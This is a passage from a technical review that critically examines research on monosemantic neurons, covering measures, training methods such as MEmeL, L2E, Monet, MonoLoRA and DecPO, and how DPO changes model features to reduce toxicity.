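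The score therefore measures how rarely a neuron fires, not whether the inputs it fires on share a meaning. A neuron that fires on all French text and nothing else scores about 1 if half of the text is in French. A neuron that fires on 1% of inputs scores close to 100, whether those inputs all mention the same chemical compound or are an unrelated mix of citations, web requests and Korean. The score is also calculated for each activation separately, and its average over all of a neuron's inputs is always close to 1, so the average can't be used to rank neurons.

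In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) checked the score against sparse probing in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The ten neurons that the probes ranked as most monosemantic scored much higher on inputs with their own feature than on other inputs. They also scored higher than randomly chosen neurons did on the features that suited them best. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the score reflects having a single meaning or just firing rarely, because a neuron that fires on only one of several programming languages does both. A stricter test would use polysemantic neurons that fire equally rarely. Gurnee and colleagues describe plausible candidates in the early layers of Pythia models, including a neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

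### Suppressing high-scoring neurons

MEmeL, the training method in *Learning from Emergence*, finds the highest-scoring activation and replaces it with the neuron's mean activation. Later layers then can't use the original activation, which should make them rely on other neurons.

The difficulty is what happens in the earlier layers. Suppose that a neuron has a mean of 1 and outputs 7 for a picture of a cat, and that this helps the model recognise the cat. The obvious way to replace 7 with 1 is to add −6 as a fixed constant. But training then finds that the output is too low and pushes it up, so the next time the neuron produces, say, 8 before the correction. The neuron has become more specialised in cats. MEmeL instead computes

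z′ = −z + [z̄ + z]

where training treats the bracket as a constant. The value of z′ is still the mean, 1, but the minus sign reverses the direction of the update. Pushing z′ up now pushes z down, perhaps from 7 to 6.

Wang and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning existing models. With BERT, a 2018 language model that classifies text instead of generating it, the average score on the GLUE collection of language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2. Most of the net gain came from two of the nine scores, for judging grammar and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Image classification accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points in two of three Swin-Transformer models and did not change in the largest. An error measure for rainfall forecasts fell from 309.96 to 309.94. Tuning the method's settings raised the GLUE average to 80.5 and lowered the rainfall error to 298.16, but the main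 results don't include tuned versions of the simpler methods. Wang and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant.

Even if the gains are real, it isn't clear that having fewer monosemantic neurons caused them. In the largest image model, a single training update with MEmeL lowered the score by 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% for ordinary training. Adding the fixed constant raised it by 0.044%, which should have hurt performance if high scores were harmful. Yet the constant matched MEmeL's accuracy in two of the three image models, came within 0.1 points in the third, and gave a GLUE average of 79.8, slightly above ordinary training. All of these methods withhold a model's most unusual activations, so they may simply work as regularisation, which makes training harder in some way so that the model memorises less.

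### Suppressing them from the start

Fine-tuning starts with neurons that pretraining has already shaped. In 2025 the team applied the idea to pretraining in a successor called L2E (Learning Towards Emergence). L2E adds a penalty, log (z − z̄)², to the training loss for the highest-scoring 2% of activations in a layer, whereas the earlier method overwrote activations.

The team chose 2% using the False Killing Rate. For each neuron, they found the category of text on which it scored highest, such as a particular language. The False Killing Rate is the share of suppressed activations that occurred on text from any other category. In all six models, this rate was lowest at a setting of about 2%. L2E also uses a moving threshold instead of sorting every score at each step, so it added 1.5% to the time per training step at 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 27% for MEmeL.

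They trained Pythia models of three sizes with L2E on the two middle layers, for 14,300 steps instead of the usual 143,000. They also trained models with dropout, a standard regularisation method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. The table shows average accuracy on three question-answering tests (ARC-Challenge, PIQA and SciQ) with zero or five worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters | Examples in the prompt | Ordinary training | Dropout | L2E |
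|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0 | 46.7% | 46.5% | 47.8% |
| 70 million | 5 | 39.1% | 39.3% | 40.9% |
| 410 million | 0 | 52.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| 410 million | 5 | 44.2% | 44.1% | 44.8% |
| 2.8 billion | 0 | 56.4% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| 2.8 billion | 5 | 46.7% | 46.8% | 47.1% |

L2E beat ordinary training in every row, by about 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. This is the best evidence for the view that suppressing these activations helps, because the models differ only in how they were trained. But the gains are small and don't grow with model size, and dropout did just as well in one case. Every model scored between 17% and 24% on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four possible answers. That is worse than random guessing, so the differences on that test mean little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 10% of normal pretraining is not enough to validate the method.

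Another problem is that the team applied L2E to the output of each transformer block, which is part of the residual stream, rather than to the hidden layer of the feed-forward block. They count 5,242,880 "neurons" in one layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, ten times as many as Gurnee and colleagues count in all of the largest Pythia model they studied, so the two teams must be using the word differently. There is little reason to expect features to line up with single positions in the residual stream, so a benefit from penalising unusual values there is weak evidence about whether monosemantic neurons are harmful.

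### Does monosemanticity fall as models grow?

Wang's hypothesis assumes that larger models are less monosemantic. To test this, the L2E team sampled 1,000 neurons from each of six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each neuron's scores on its best category of text with its scores on all text. The difference shrank as models grew, whether the categories were natural languages, programming languages or sources of text.

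This shows that a random neuron in a larger model is less strongly linked to any of a few broad categories. It might be more polysemantic, or it might have a narrower specialty. If a French neuron splits into several neurons for different kinds of French text, each new neuron will fire on only part of the French examples and look less like a French neuron.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, looked at the same question with a measure that Gurnee and colleagues had proposed. It needs no text at all, only each neuron's input weights and its bias, or learned offset. Overlapping features call for large weights and a negative bias, so the measure is the length of the neuron's weight vector times its bias. For n features that never occur together and are packed into two dimensions, Yan and colleagues give its value as

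cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

This value is −1 for 6 features and about −4.2 for 10, so a more negative value suggests more superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found the most negative values in early layers, where they had also found superposition directly. In one example, three neurons each fired on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations picked out "social security" almost perfectly.

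By this measure, monosemanticity has no consistent relationship with size. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters was more monosemantic than the one with 6.9 billion, which fits Wang's hypothesis, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion model. GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) were more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium (355 million), while GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) was less monosemantic than all three.

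Yan and colleagues caution that differences in training data and methods can make such comparisons unreliable, so they instead study changes within a single model during preference training. Their caution applies most to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The Pythia models all share the same training data, so the irregular pattern among them is harder to dismiss. However, the measure comes from an idealised arrangement of features and can't be used on Llama models, which have no biases. The two indirect measures disagree about the same family of models, so the claim that monosemanticity falls with size remains unproven.

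### Building a model from specialised parts

If monosemantic parts were harmful, forcing a model to use more of them should make it noticeably worse. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, tested a design of this kind, a mixture-of-experts model with 262,144 tiny experts in every layer. Storing that many separate experts would take far too many parameters, so Monet assembles them from shared pieces. In one version, each layer has 512 possible first halves and 512 possible second halves, and every pairing is an expert:

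Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Here U and V are weight matrices, b and c are biases, and σ is an activation function. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairings, but the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. The training loss is also lower when the model sends each token to particular experts with high confidence. A second version, which divides each expert into a left and a right part, scored better.

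Park and colleagues trained Monet and ordinary Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests for the better version of Monet.

| Parameters (Llama / Monet) | No examples (Llama / Monet) | Five examples (Llama / Monet) |
|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3% / 45.3% | 49.2% / 48.5% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4% / 47.8% | 51.8% / 51.0% |
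| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0% / 51.1% | 56.7% / 55.0% |

Monet scored 0.6 to 1.7 points lower despite having 8 to 10% more parameters, so its design reduces performance modestly. Adding an SAE to a finished model reduces performance far more. When Park and colleagues replaced the feed-forward outputs of Gemma 2 2B with the reconstructions of published SAEs, average zero-shot accuracy fell from 57.1% to 47.3%.

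Some of Monet's experts look convincingly monosemantic, such as one that responds to the names of US states. Others seem to have labels that fit only loosely. The strongest examples for an expert labeled "chemical compounds" include products called Formula F1 and Formula F2, and seven of the ten strongest for an expert labeled "bay areas" are the word "Water" in names such as San Diego County Water Authority. Each expert also shares weights with every other expert built from the same half, so the experts aren't fully independent.

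Deleting experts gives stronger evidence of specialisation. In a version of Monet trained on code, deleting the experts used mainly for Python lowered the share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, but lowered the average for five other languages by only 1.1. Deleting the JavaScript experts had a weaker effect, with a drop of 9.1 points for JavaScript and 1.4 for the others.

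The team also removed experts whose use correlated with toxic text. Removing 4.1% of experts lowered the probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt from 93% to 77%, while average test accuracy stayed at 47.8%. Removing 14.4% lowered the probability to 56% and accuracy to 46.7%. Park and colleagues say that Monet can be edited without degrading general performance, but this is true only of mild edits. The team made these edits to a pretrained model. They also trained a chat version of Monet, but used it to generate descriptions of experts, not to test whether specialisation improves alignment.

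### Sparse weights and simpler circuits

Gao and colleagues take a more drastic approach with their weight-sparse transformers, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons.

To find out whether this worked, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do it while everything else stayed fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar prediction loss. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on its task.

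One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons in the first feed-forward block. One fires on any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

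Even these models aren't fully monosemantic. Some parts with a clear role in one task also respond to other things in ordinary code, and the models still spread concepts over several shared parts in more complex tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition within small groups of neurons may be fundamentally useful, or that much wider models might eliminate it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

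Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser made predictions worse. These drawbacks are not due to monosemanticity alone, partly because current hardware handles scattered zeros inefficiently and the training procedure leaves many neurons permanently inactive. At least in small models trained on Python code, a sparse model can match the loss of a dense one with much simpler circuits.

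### Noisy data and an aligned model

Most of these comparisons use clean test questions and ordinary training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, argue that monosemantic features are useful when the data is noisy. They began with image models trained to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture. To make the features more monosemantic, they either trained the model with a ReLU on its outputs or added an SAE afterwards. They then froze the features and trained a simple classifier to sort images into 100 types.

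With correct labels, accuracy was 66.8% for both ordinary and ReLU features and 66.1% for SAE features. When 90% of the training labels were replaced with random wrong ones, accuracy fell to 34.5% with ordinary features, 48.1% with ReLU features and 45.7% with SAE features. The ReLU approach also helped when the model was fine-tuned on only a tenth of the images. It raised accuracy on new images from 49.2% to 52.9% and lowered accuracy on the training images, which suggests that the model was memorising less.

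The ReLU features are "monosemantic" only relative to ordinary features. For each feature, the team measured the share of the images activating it that came from the most common type. This share averaged 1% for ordinary features, which is no better than chance with 100 types, and about 12% for the ReLU features. Most of the images that activated a typical ReLU feature therefore still came from other types.

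Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a version of Elhage's toy network with 40 features and 20 dimensions, where the task was to identify the largest feature. Without noise, shared dimensions gave 58% accuracy and dedicated ones 50%. With 90% of the labels wrong, dedicated dimensions did better, at 31% against 26%. In their analysis, noise blurs the boundary between classes faster when features share a dimension. Preference data is also noisy, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better. Dedicated dimensions could plausibly help there too, but none of these experiments used preference data.

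Their experiment on an aligned model concerns a different risk, that further fine-tuning can damage safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and with MonoLoRA, their own variant that makes the updates sparse. They used two datasets, SST2, which contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and Dolly, which contains instructions with example responses. A separate model, ShieldGemma, rated the harmfulness of the answers to a set of unsafe prompts, with lower scores being safer.

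| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | MonoLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Harmfulness | 4.83 | 7.90 | 3.53 |
| SST2 | Accuracy on the task | 88.65% | 92.78% | 94.84% |
| Dolly | Harmfulness | 4.83 | 6.12 | 6.04 |
| Dolly | Overlap with reference responses | 10.21 | 14.08 | 14.48 |

On SST2, MonoLoRA was better on both measures and left the model safer than before. On Dolly, which is closer to how people use a chat model, the difference in harmfulness was tiny, although MonoLoRA had a somewhat larger advantage on a second safety rating (22.6 against 23.8, where lower is better).

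Zhang and colleagues intervened on an aligned model, but their results don't establish that monosemantic neurons protect alignment. They didn't check what individual neurons respond to. Instead, they measured monosemanticity by the share of zeros among intermediate activations, which was 0% with LoRA and between 37% and 46% with MonoLoRA. More zeros need not mean more single-concept neurons, as Bricken's models with a single active neuron showed. Sparse updates might also preserve safety training just by changing the model less. Comparing MonoLoRA with a dense update of the same overall size would help separate these explanations.

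## Does making activations less alike during preference training improve alignment?

Wang and colleagues want developers to suppress monosemantic neurons. Yan and colleagues found no reliable link between monosemanticity and model size, and they concluded from experiments with preference training that developers should encourage monosemanticity instead. They added a term to the DPO loss that penalises a model for responding to different inputs with similar activations. Llama models trained this way beat models trained with ordinary DPO on all three tasks tested. However, the team never measured monosemantic neurons or activation sparsity directly, so it's not clear that either explains the improvement.

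### How DPO alone changes activations

The team first measured the effect of DPO without any added term. For GPT-2 medium, large and XL, they computed the product of input weights and bias that Gurnee and colleagues had proposed as a sign of superposition. By this measure, DPO made all three models more monosemantic.

Llama models have no biases, so the team instead calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity between activations for different inputs, which they call feature decorrelation. For each of three preference datasets, they trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and compared it with the original model on 1,000 random texts from the same dataset. Activations for different texts were less alike after DPO.

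This is decorrelation across inputs, and it can increase without any neuron becoming more specialised. Suppose two inputs have the activations (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.9. If training halves the first number, which the inputs share, the similarity falls to 0.69, even though the two neurons that tell the inputs apart behave as before.

The comparison also lacks a control for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses, which might have the same effect. If it did, the effect would have little to do with preferences. Yan and colleagues later apply SFT to the same datasets but report only its test scores.

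As further evidence that DPO makes neurons more specialised, they cite *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which studied how DPO reduces toxic output. They read it as showing that subtracting a few toxicity-related vectors made a GPT-2 model much less toxic if it had been through DPO, and had a much smaller effect if it had not. A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues), attributes only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect to toxic neurons, which makes it less likely that a few specialised neurons explain what DPO does.

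The team also tracked decorrelation during training on the toxicity data. It rose quickly and then fell. They interpret the fall as overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. This is plausible, since other researchers have found that DPO overfits, but the team doesn't show that test scores fell at the same point. Activations might also become more alike because the model is learning to continue every toxic prompt in a similar, harmless way.

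### The DecPO penalty

The new method, Decorrelated Policy Optimization (DecPO), adds one term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss + 0.0001 × ‖ZZᵀ − I‖²

Z can be read as a table with one row of activations per input. ZZᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two:

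‖ZZᵀ − I‖² = Σᵢ (zᵢ·zᵢ − 1)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (zᵢ·zⱼ)²

The first sum pulls the length of every activation vector toward 1. The second pushes the vectors for different inputs toward right angles with each other. The formula needs several inputs at once, because with a single input it would constrain only the length of one vector.

As written, the penalty can fall a long way without any change in cosine similarity. For example, two activation vectors of length 3 with a cosine of 0.5 each have a dot product of 9 with themselves and 4.5 with each other, so the penalty is 2 × 8² + 2 × 4.5², or 168.5. Making the vectors orthogonal lowers it to 128. Halving their lengths without changing the angle lowers it to 5.7. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before computing the penalty would remove this effect, but the formula doesn't include that step.

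Yan and colleagues note that penalties of this type are common in self-supervised learning, where they encourage diverse features. Many of those methods compare the columns of the table (the neurons) instead of the rows (the inputs). With raw activations, this choice doesn't affect training because the two penalties differ only by a constant, the number of neurons minus the number of inputs. But a batch usually contains far fewer inputs than a layer has neurons, so the model can make all the inputs orthogonal while its neurons remain redundant. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) have length 1 and are at right angles, so their penalty is zero, even though the first two neurons are identical and so are the last two.

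The team applied the penalty in one transformer block at a time. On the toxicity data, decorrelation still rose and then fell, but it ended clearly higher than with ordinary DPO, and the gap was widest late in training. The penalty therefore made activations less alike, at least by the team's own measure.

### Results on three tasks

The team trained three models: Llama-2-7B, which is only pretrained, and Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned. They used three datasets:

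- **Toxicity** has 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia text, from the work by Lee and colleagues. The models almost always continued ordinary text harmlessly, so the team tested them on a harder set of prompts designed to provoke toxic text.
- **Cognitive reframing** pairs a positive and a negative thought about the same situation, and the model should produce the positive one.
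- **Sycophancy** gives the model a description of a user and two answers to choose from. The model should choose the answer that doesn't match the user's views.

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judged whether each output met the criterion for its task. The table gives the scores in percent. "Prompting" means the model received no further training, and "DPO + L1" adds a penalty on the absolute size of activations, a common way to encourage sparsity.

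| Model | Task | Prompting | SFT | DPO | DPO + L1 | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Toxicity | 16.0 | 26.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Cognitive reframing | 13.3 | 31.7 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Sycophancy | 20.0 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Toxicity | 18.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Cognitive reframing | 66.7 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
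| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Sycophancy | 44.4 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Toxicity | 38.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Cognitive reframing | 81.0 | 72.5 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Sycophancy | 2.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

DecPO beat ordinary DPO in all nine rows, by 7.5 points on average. If the two methods were equally good and the rows were independent, DecPO would win all nine about once in 512 times. The average gain was 8.4 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two models that were already aligned.

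Yan and colleagues say that the L1 penalty did worse than theirs in every setup, but in their own results for Llama 3 on toxicity, L1 scored 58.0 and DecPO 57.0. (The average gain of 3.8 points that they report for Llama 3 fits only if 57.0 is DecPO's score.) A one-point difference hardly matters, and DecPO won the other eight comparisons with L1, though by only 0.6 points for Llama 3 on cognitive reframing.

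The paper's claim that every form of training improved on prompting is also false. DPO made Llama-2-7B worse on sycophancy and Llama 3 worse on cognitive reframing. Part of DecPO's advantage therefore comes from comparing it with DPO runs that went badly, and better-tuned DPO might have closed some of the gap. SimDPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probability over the length of a response and aims for a set reward margin, matched or trailed ordinary DPO in most comparisons and was 21 points worse for Llama-2-7B-Chat on sycophancy.

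The team says the gains were smaller for larger models, but Llama-3-8B has only slightly more parameters than Llama-2-7B. The two generations differ much more in their training, which is a more likely explanation than size.

The reliability of the scores also depends on how the layer was chosen. Performance was highly sensitive to which layer received the penalty, with middle layers working best for toxicity and very early ones for cognitive reframing. The team suggests that a constraint in an early layer has cumulative effects on later ones. If the team chose the layer for each task by its test score, DecPO had many chances to get a lucky result, while ordinary DPO, which has no layer to choose, had only one. Choosing the layer on separate data would remove this advantage.

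### Problems with the scores

The team reports no error bars and doesn't say how many test examples it used. All 18 toxicity scores, including those for SimDPO, are whole percentages, which is consistent with a test set of 100 prompts. With that many prompts, DecPO's leads of 12 and 13 points over DPO for the two Llama 2 models would be about 1.7 and 1.9 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent samples, so neither lead would be convincing alone.

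The sycophancy test may have been even smaller. Of its 18 scores, 15 are multiples of 1/45, so it probably had about 45 examples. DecPO's improvement from 13.3% to 17.8% for Llama 3 would then be a change from 6 answers to 8, and its improvement for Llama-2-7B would be a change from 5 to 10. DecPO won all nine comparisons, which is stronger evidence than any single result.

It is also unclear whether higher sycophancy scores are better. The judge was told to return YES for a success on toxicity and cognitive reframing, but for a sycophantic answer on sycophancy. If the table reports the share of YES verdicts, DecPO produced the most sycophantic model in every case. The team probably reversed the scores, since SFT trained the models to give non-sycophantic answers and raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 44.4 to 64.4, which would be odd if high scores were bad. But the paper should state this,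 because three of the nine comparisons depend on it.

Even with the right sign, the task measures something narrower than sycophancy. In one example, the user sees suffering behind every animal product. The preferred answer is that people can consume them responsibly and ethically, and the rejected answer is that using animals is indefensible. A model can do well by disagreeing with the user whether or not the user is right, while an honest model would sometimes agree.

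The toxicity score has a different complication, because an answer passed only if it was non-toxic and continued the text without refusing. Llama-2-7B-Chat usually began its answers with an apology and a refusal, which helps explain why it scored lower than the unaligned Llama-2-7B after the same DPO training (30.0 against 44.0). DecPO raised the chat model's score by 13 points, but that could mean fewer toxic continuations, fewer refusals, or both, so the gain alone doesn't show that the model became safer.

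The cognitive reframing judge checked only whether a thought was positive, so it would pass a cheerful answer that didn't help the person. Yan and colleagues justify using a language model as the judge by citing earlier work in which such judgements correlated well with people's, but they don't report a check against people on these three tasks.

### From dissimilar activations to monosemantic neurons

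Even if the gains are real, monosemantic neurons may not have produced them. Yan and colleagues start from Wang's Monosemantic Scale, (z − z̄)²/S², and treat S² as a constant, which leaves only the variance of activations across inputs. They then use decorrelation as a proxy for this variance.

The second step works reasonably well. When all activation vectors have length 1, the variances of the neurons sum to 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The first step fails unless every neuron has the same variance. Wang's scale gives a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs a far higher score than one that fires on half of them. But if both output 1 when they fire, the one that fires less often has the lower variance, so the simplified version ranks them in the opposite order.

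A more basic limitation is that cosine similarity contains no information about individual neurons. In the earlier example of two orthogonal features, a 45-degree rotation can turn neurons that each respond to one concept into neurons that respond to both. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the cosines and DecPO's penalty stay the same, and neither can distinguish monosemantic neurons from polysemantic ones.

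Correlation between neurons can reveal that they mix several features, but only in some cases. Yan and colleagues argue that such neurons must be highly correlated, but two independent features, each with a variance of 1 and its own neuron, are a counterexample. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees mixes the features completely but leaves the covariance between the neurons at zero. If the features have variances of 1 and 4, the same rotation gives each neuron a variance of 2.5, and their covariance has magnitude 1.5, for a correlation of magnitude 0.6. Correlation can therefore reveal this kind of mixing only when the features differ in scale. A penalty that pushes the neurons' covariance matrix toward the identity pushes them toward equal variances and zero correlation, so correlation can't reveal mixing there.

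The team acknowledges that they have no strict proof that monosemanticity and decorrelation are related. They also say that they used only similarity between samples and did not build the labelled inputs needed to probe individual neurons.

They also looked directly at what neurons represent. After training Llama-2-7B with DecPO, they took the most prominent feed-forward dimension in several layers and used the model's output matrix to find the tokens it promotes. In the last layer, these were words such as "killed", "attacked" and "injured" for the toxicity data, and "grateful", "angry" and "proud" for cognitive reframing. In the early layers, they were mostly meaningless fragments. The last-layer result is encouraging, but it isn't evidence for the penalty, because there is no comparison with a model trained with ordinary DPO. The output matrix is also applied directly to the last layer's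 output, so last-layer dimensions should be easier to translate into words in any model.

### The evidence for activation sparsity

Yan and colleagues say in the abstract of the published version that the method "enhances representation diversity and activation sparsity". Their evidence for sparsity is that activations varied more across the dimensions of a layer with DecPO than with DPO in the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, especially in Llama-2-7B. If an input activates only a few neurons strongly, the variance will be high because many activations are near zero and a few are far from it.

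But a dense vector can have higher variance than a sparse one. The vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) has no zeros and a variance of 0.25. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) is 75% zeros and has a variance of 0.1875. Both have length 1. In general, for a vector of length L with d entries,

variance = L²/d − (mean of the entries)²

so variance depends only on the vector's length and its mean. Doubling every activation would quadruple the variance without adding a single zero. The higher variance in the deeper layers could simply mean that DecPO made the activation vectors longer there.

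Another problem is that Yan and colleagues define a Llama model's activations as the values alone (xV in the SwiGLU formula) and set the gate aside as a scaling factor. A neuron with a large value and a gate near zero therefore looks highly active, even though it contributes almost nothing. The CETT rule of Luo and colleagues would be a much better test of sparsity because it measures how much each neuron contributes to the block's output. Without a test like this, it is unknown whether DecPO increases activation sparsity.

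The L1 penalty targeted sparsity more directly but did little for performance. It beat DPO in five rows and lost in four, with an average gain of 0.6 points. It helped Llama-2-7B on every task but hurt Llama-2-7B-Chat on every task. The team also tried replacing SiLU with ReLU, the most direct route because it would make many activations exactly zero, but the model collapsed. They attribute this to having far too little fine-tuning data for the model to adjust to the new function.

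### Diverse features or ordinary regularisation

Yan and colleagues have a different explanation for why DecPO helps, which doesn't require sparsity. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ of the reward margin between them. If people prefer a response 90% of the time, the right margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. But a dataset usually records one comparison per pair, so one response appears to win 100% of the time, and the model can keep lowering its loss by raising the margin without limit. With little data, the quickest way to do this may be to exploit a shortcut, a superficial feature that happens to distinguish the preferred responses in the training set. DecPO encourages the model to use more varied features, which should make it less dependent on any one shortcut.

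The results fit part of this explanation. For Llama-2-7B, DecPO gave a higher reward margin on held-out pairs than DPO throughout training, so on average the model separated the preferred and rejected responses in new pairs more strongly. But DecPO also gave a higher margin on the training pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO's problem is driving training margins too high.

The share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly would be more informative than the average margin, which can grow even when the rankings stay the same. Suppose a model has a margin of 1 on one held-out pair and −0.5 on another. Doubling all rewards raises the average margin from 0.25 to 0.5, but the model still ranks the second pair wrongly.

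DecPO may simply work as regularisation, with the diversity of the features being incidental. Regularisation may be especially important for DPO. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that DPO loses a regularising mechanism when it drops the separate reward model, whose scores have a limited range. *Sem-DPO* (2025) lists several other additions to the DPO loss with the same aim, including entropy penalties and objectives that match the scale of true rewards. None of them involves making neurons monosemantic.

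DPO's failures may have a cause unrelated to features. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) attributes them to DPO comparing responses only with each other. DPO can make both the preferred and the rejected response less likely, and the model then drifts toward outputs that resemble neither. If this is the main problem, a penalty on activations might help simply by limiting how much the model changes.

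The L1 results are evidence against the simplest regularisation account, that any penalty on activations would produce similar gains. L1 also restrains activations, but its average gain was less than a tenth of DecPO's. However, a penalty's effect depends heavily on its weight and the layer it is applied to, so a better-chosen L1 penalty might have done more.

Dataset size doesn't settle the matter either. If DecPO mainly prevents overfitting to small datasets, it should help least on toxicity, which has the largest dataset of the three tasks. That was true for Llama 3, which gained one point on toxicity, but both Llama 2 models gained the most on that task. Since the tasks differ in many ways besides dataset size, this is only weak evidence against the overfitting explanation.

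Some experiments that need fairly little compute could distinguish between the explanations. One would stop ordinary DPO when decorrelation peaks and check whether it matches DecPO. Another would keep only the part of the penalty that controls the length of activation vectors. A third would raise β, which holds the model closer to its starting point. If any of these produced the same gains, diverse features would not be needed to explain them. If none did, the case for diversity would be much stronger, although the case for monosemantic neurons would still require measuring neurons.

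No independent replication of DecPO seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) has a similar name but decorrelates the different rewards in reinforcement learning, not the model's activations. The closest follow-up is Zhang and colleagues' work on noisy data, which shares an author, Yifei Wang, with the DecPO paper. They also tested ReLU features on a second image dataset, CIFAR-100, where these were 1.8 points less accurate than ordinary features with correct labels but 9.6 points more accurate when 90% of the labels were wrong. Their language-model experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't test whether decorrelation improves DPO. Repeating the DecPO experiment with known amounts of label noise would be a more direct test.

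## How do preference-training methods change the features inside a model?

The DecPO experiments added a penalty to DPO's loss, but it is still unclear what preference training does to a model's features without one. Researchers have compared models before and after training, first neuron by neuron and later with learned dictionaries of features. Some training methods change the internal measurements a lot but barely change test scores.

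### DPO and toxic neurons

An early detailed case is toxicity in GPT-2 medium. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's last layer to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe was 94% accurate, and its weights give a direction for toxicity. Of the 128 feed-forward neurons whose output vectors pointed most nearly in that direction, several promoted swear words or insults.

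DPO lowered one model's toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors stayed in place. Every parameter matrix or vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to a shift in the residual stream that activated the toxic neurons less. Because the model had only bypassed these neurons, a small edit to the weights could restore the toxic behaviour.

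Yang and colleagues, a team that includes Lee, later estimated that toxic neurons account for at most 24% of DPO's effect. They measured this by setting selected neurons in a pretrained model to their average activations after DPO and leaving the rest unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, while changing only the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it to 0.488, about 3% of the effect. Most of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, for a net reduction.

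Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether their vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Changing all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, and slightly less in the other two models. This is weaker support for a four-part mechanism than it seems, because the four groups together include every neuron that moved in the helpful direction. Changing only those neurons could easily reduce toxicity more than DPO, which also moved other neurons in the unhelpful direction.

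### Six methods on three models

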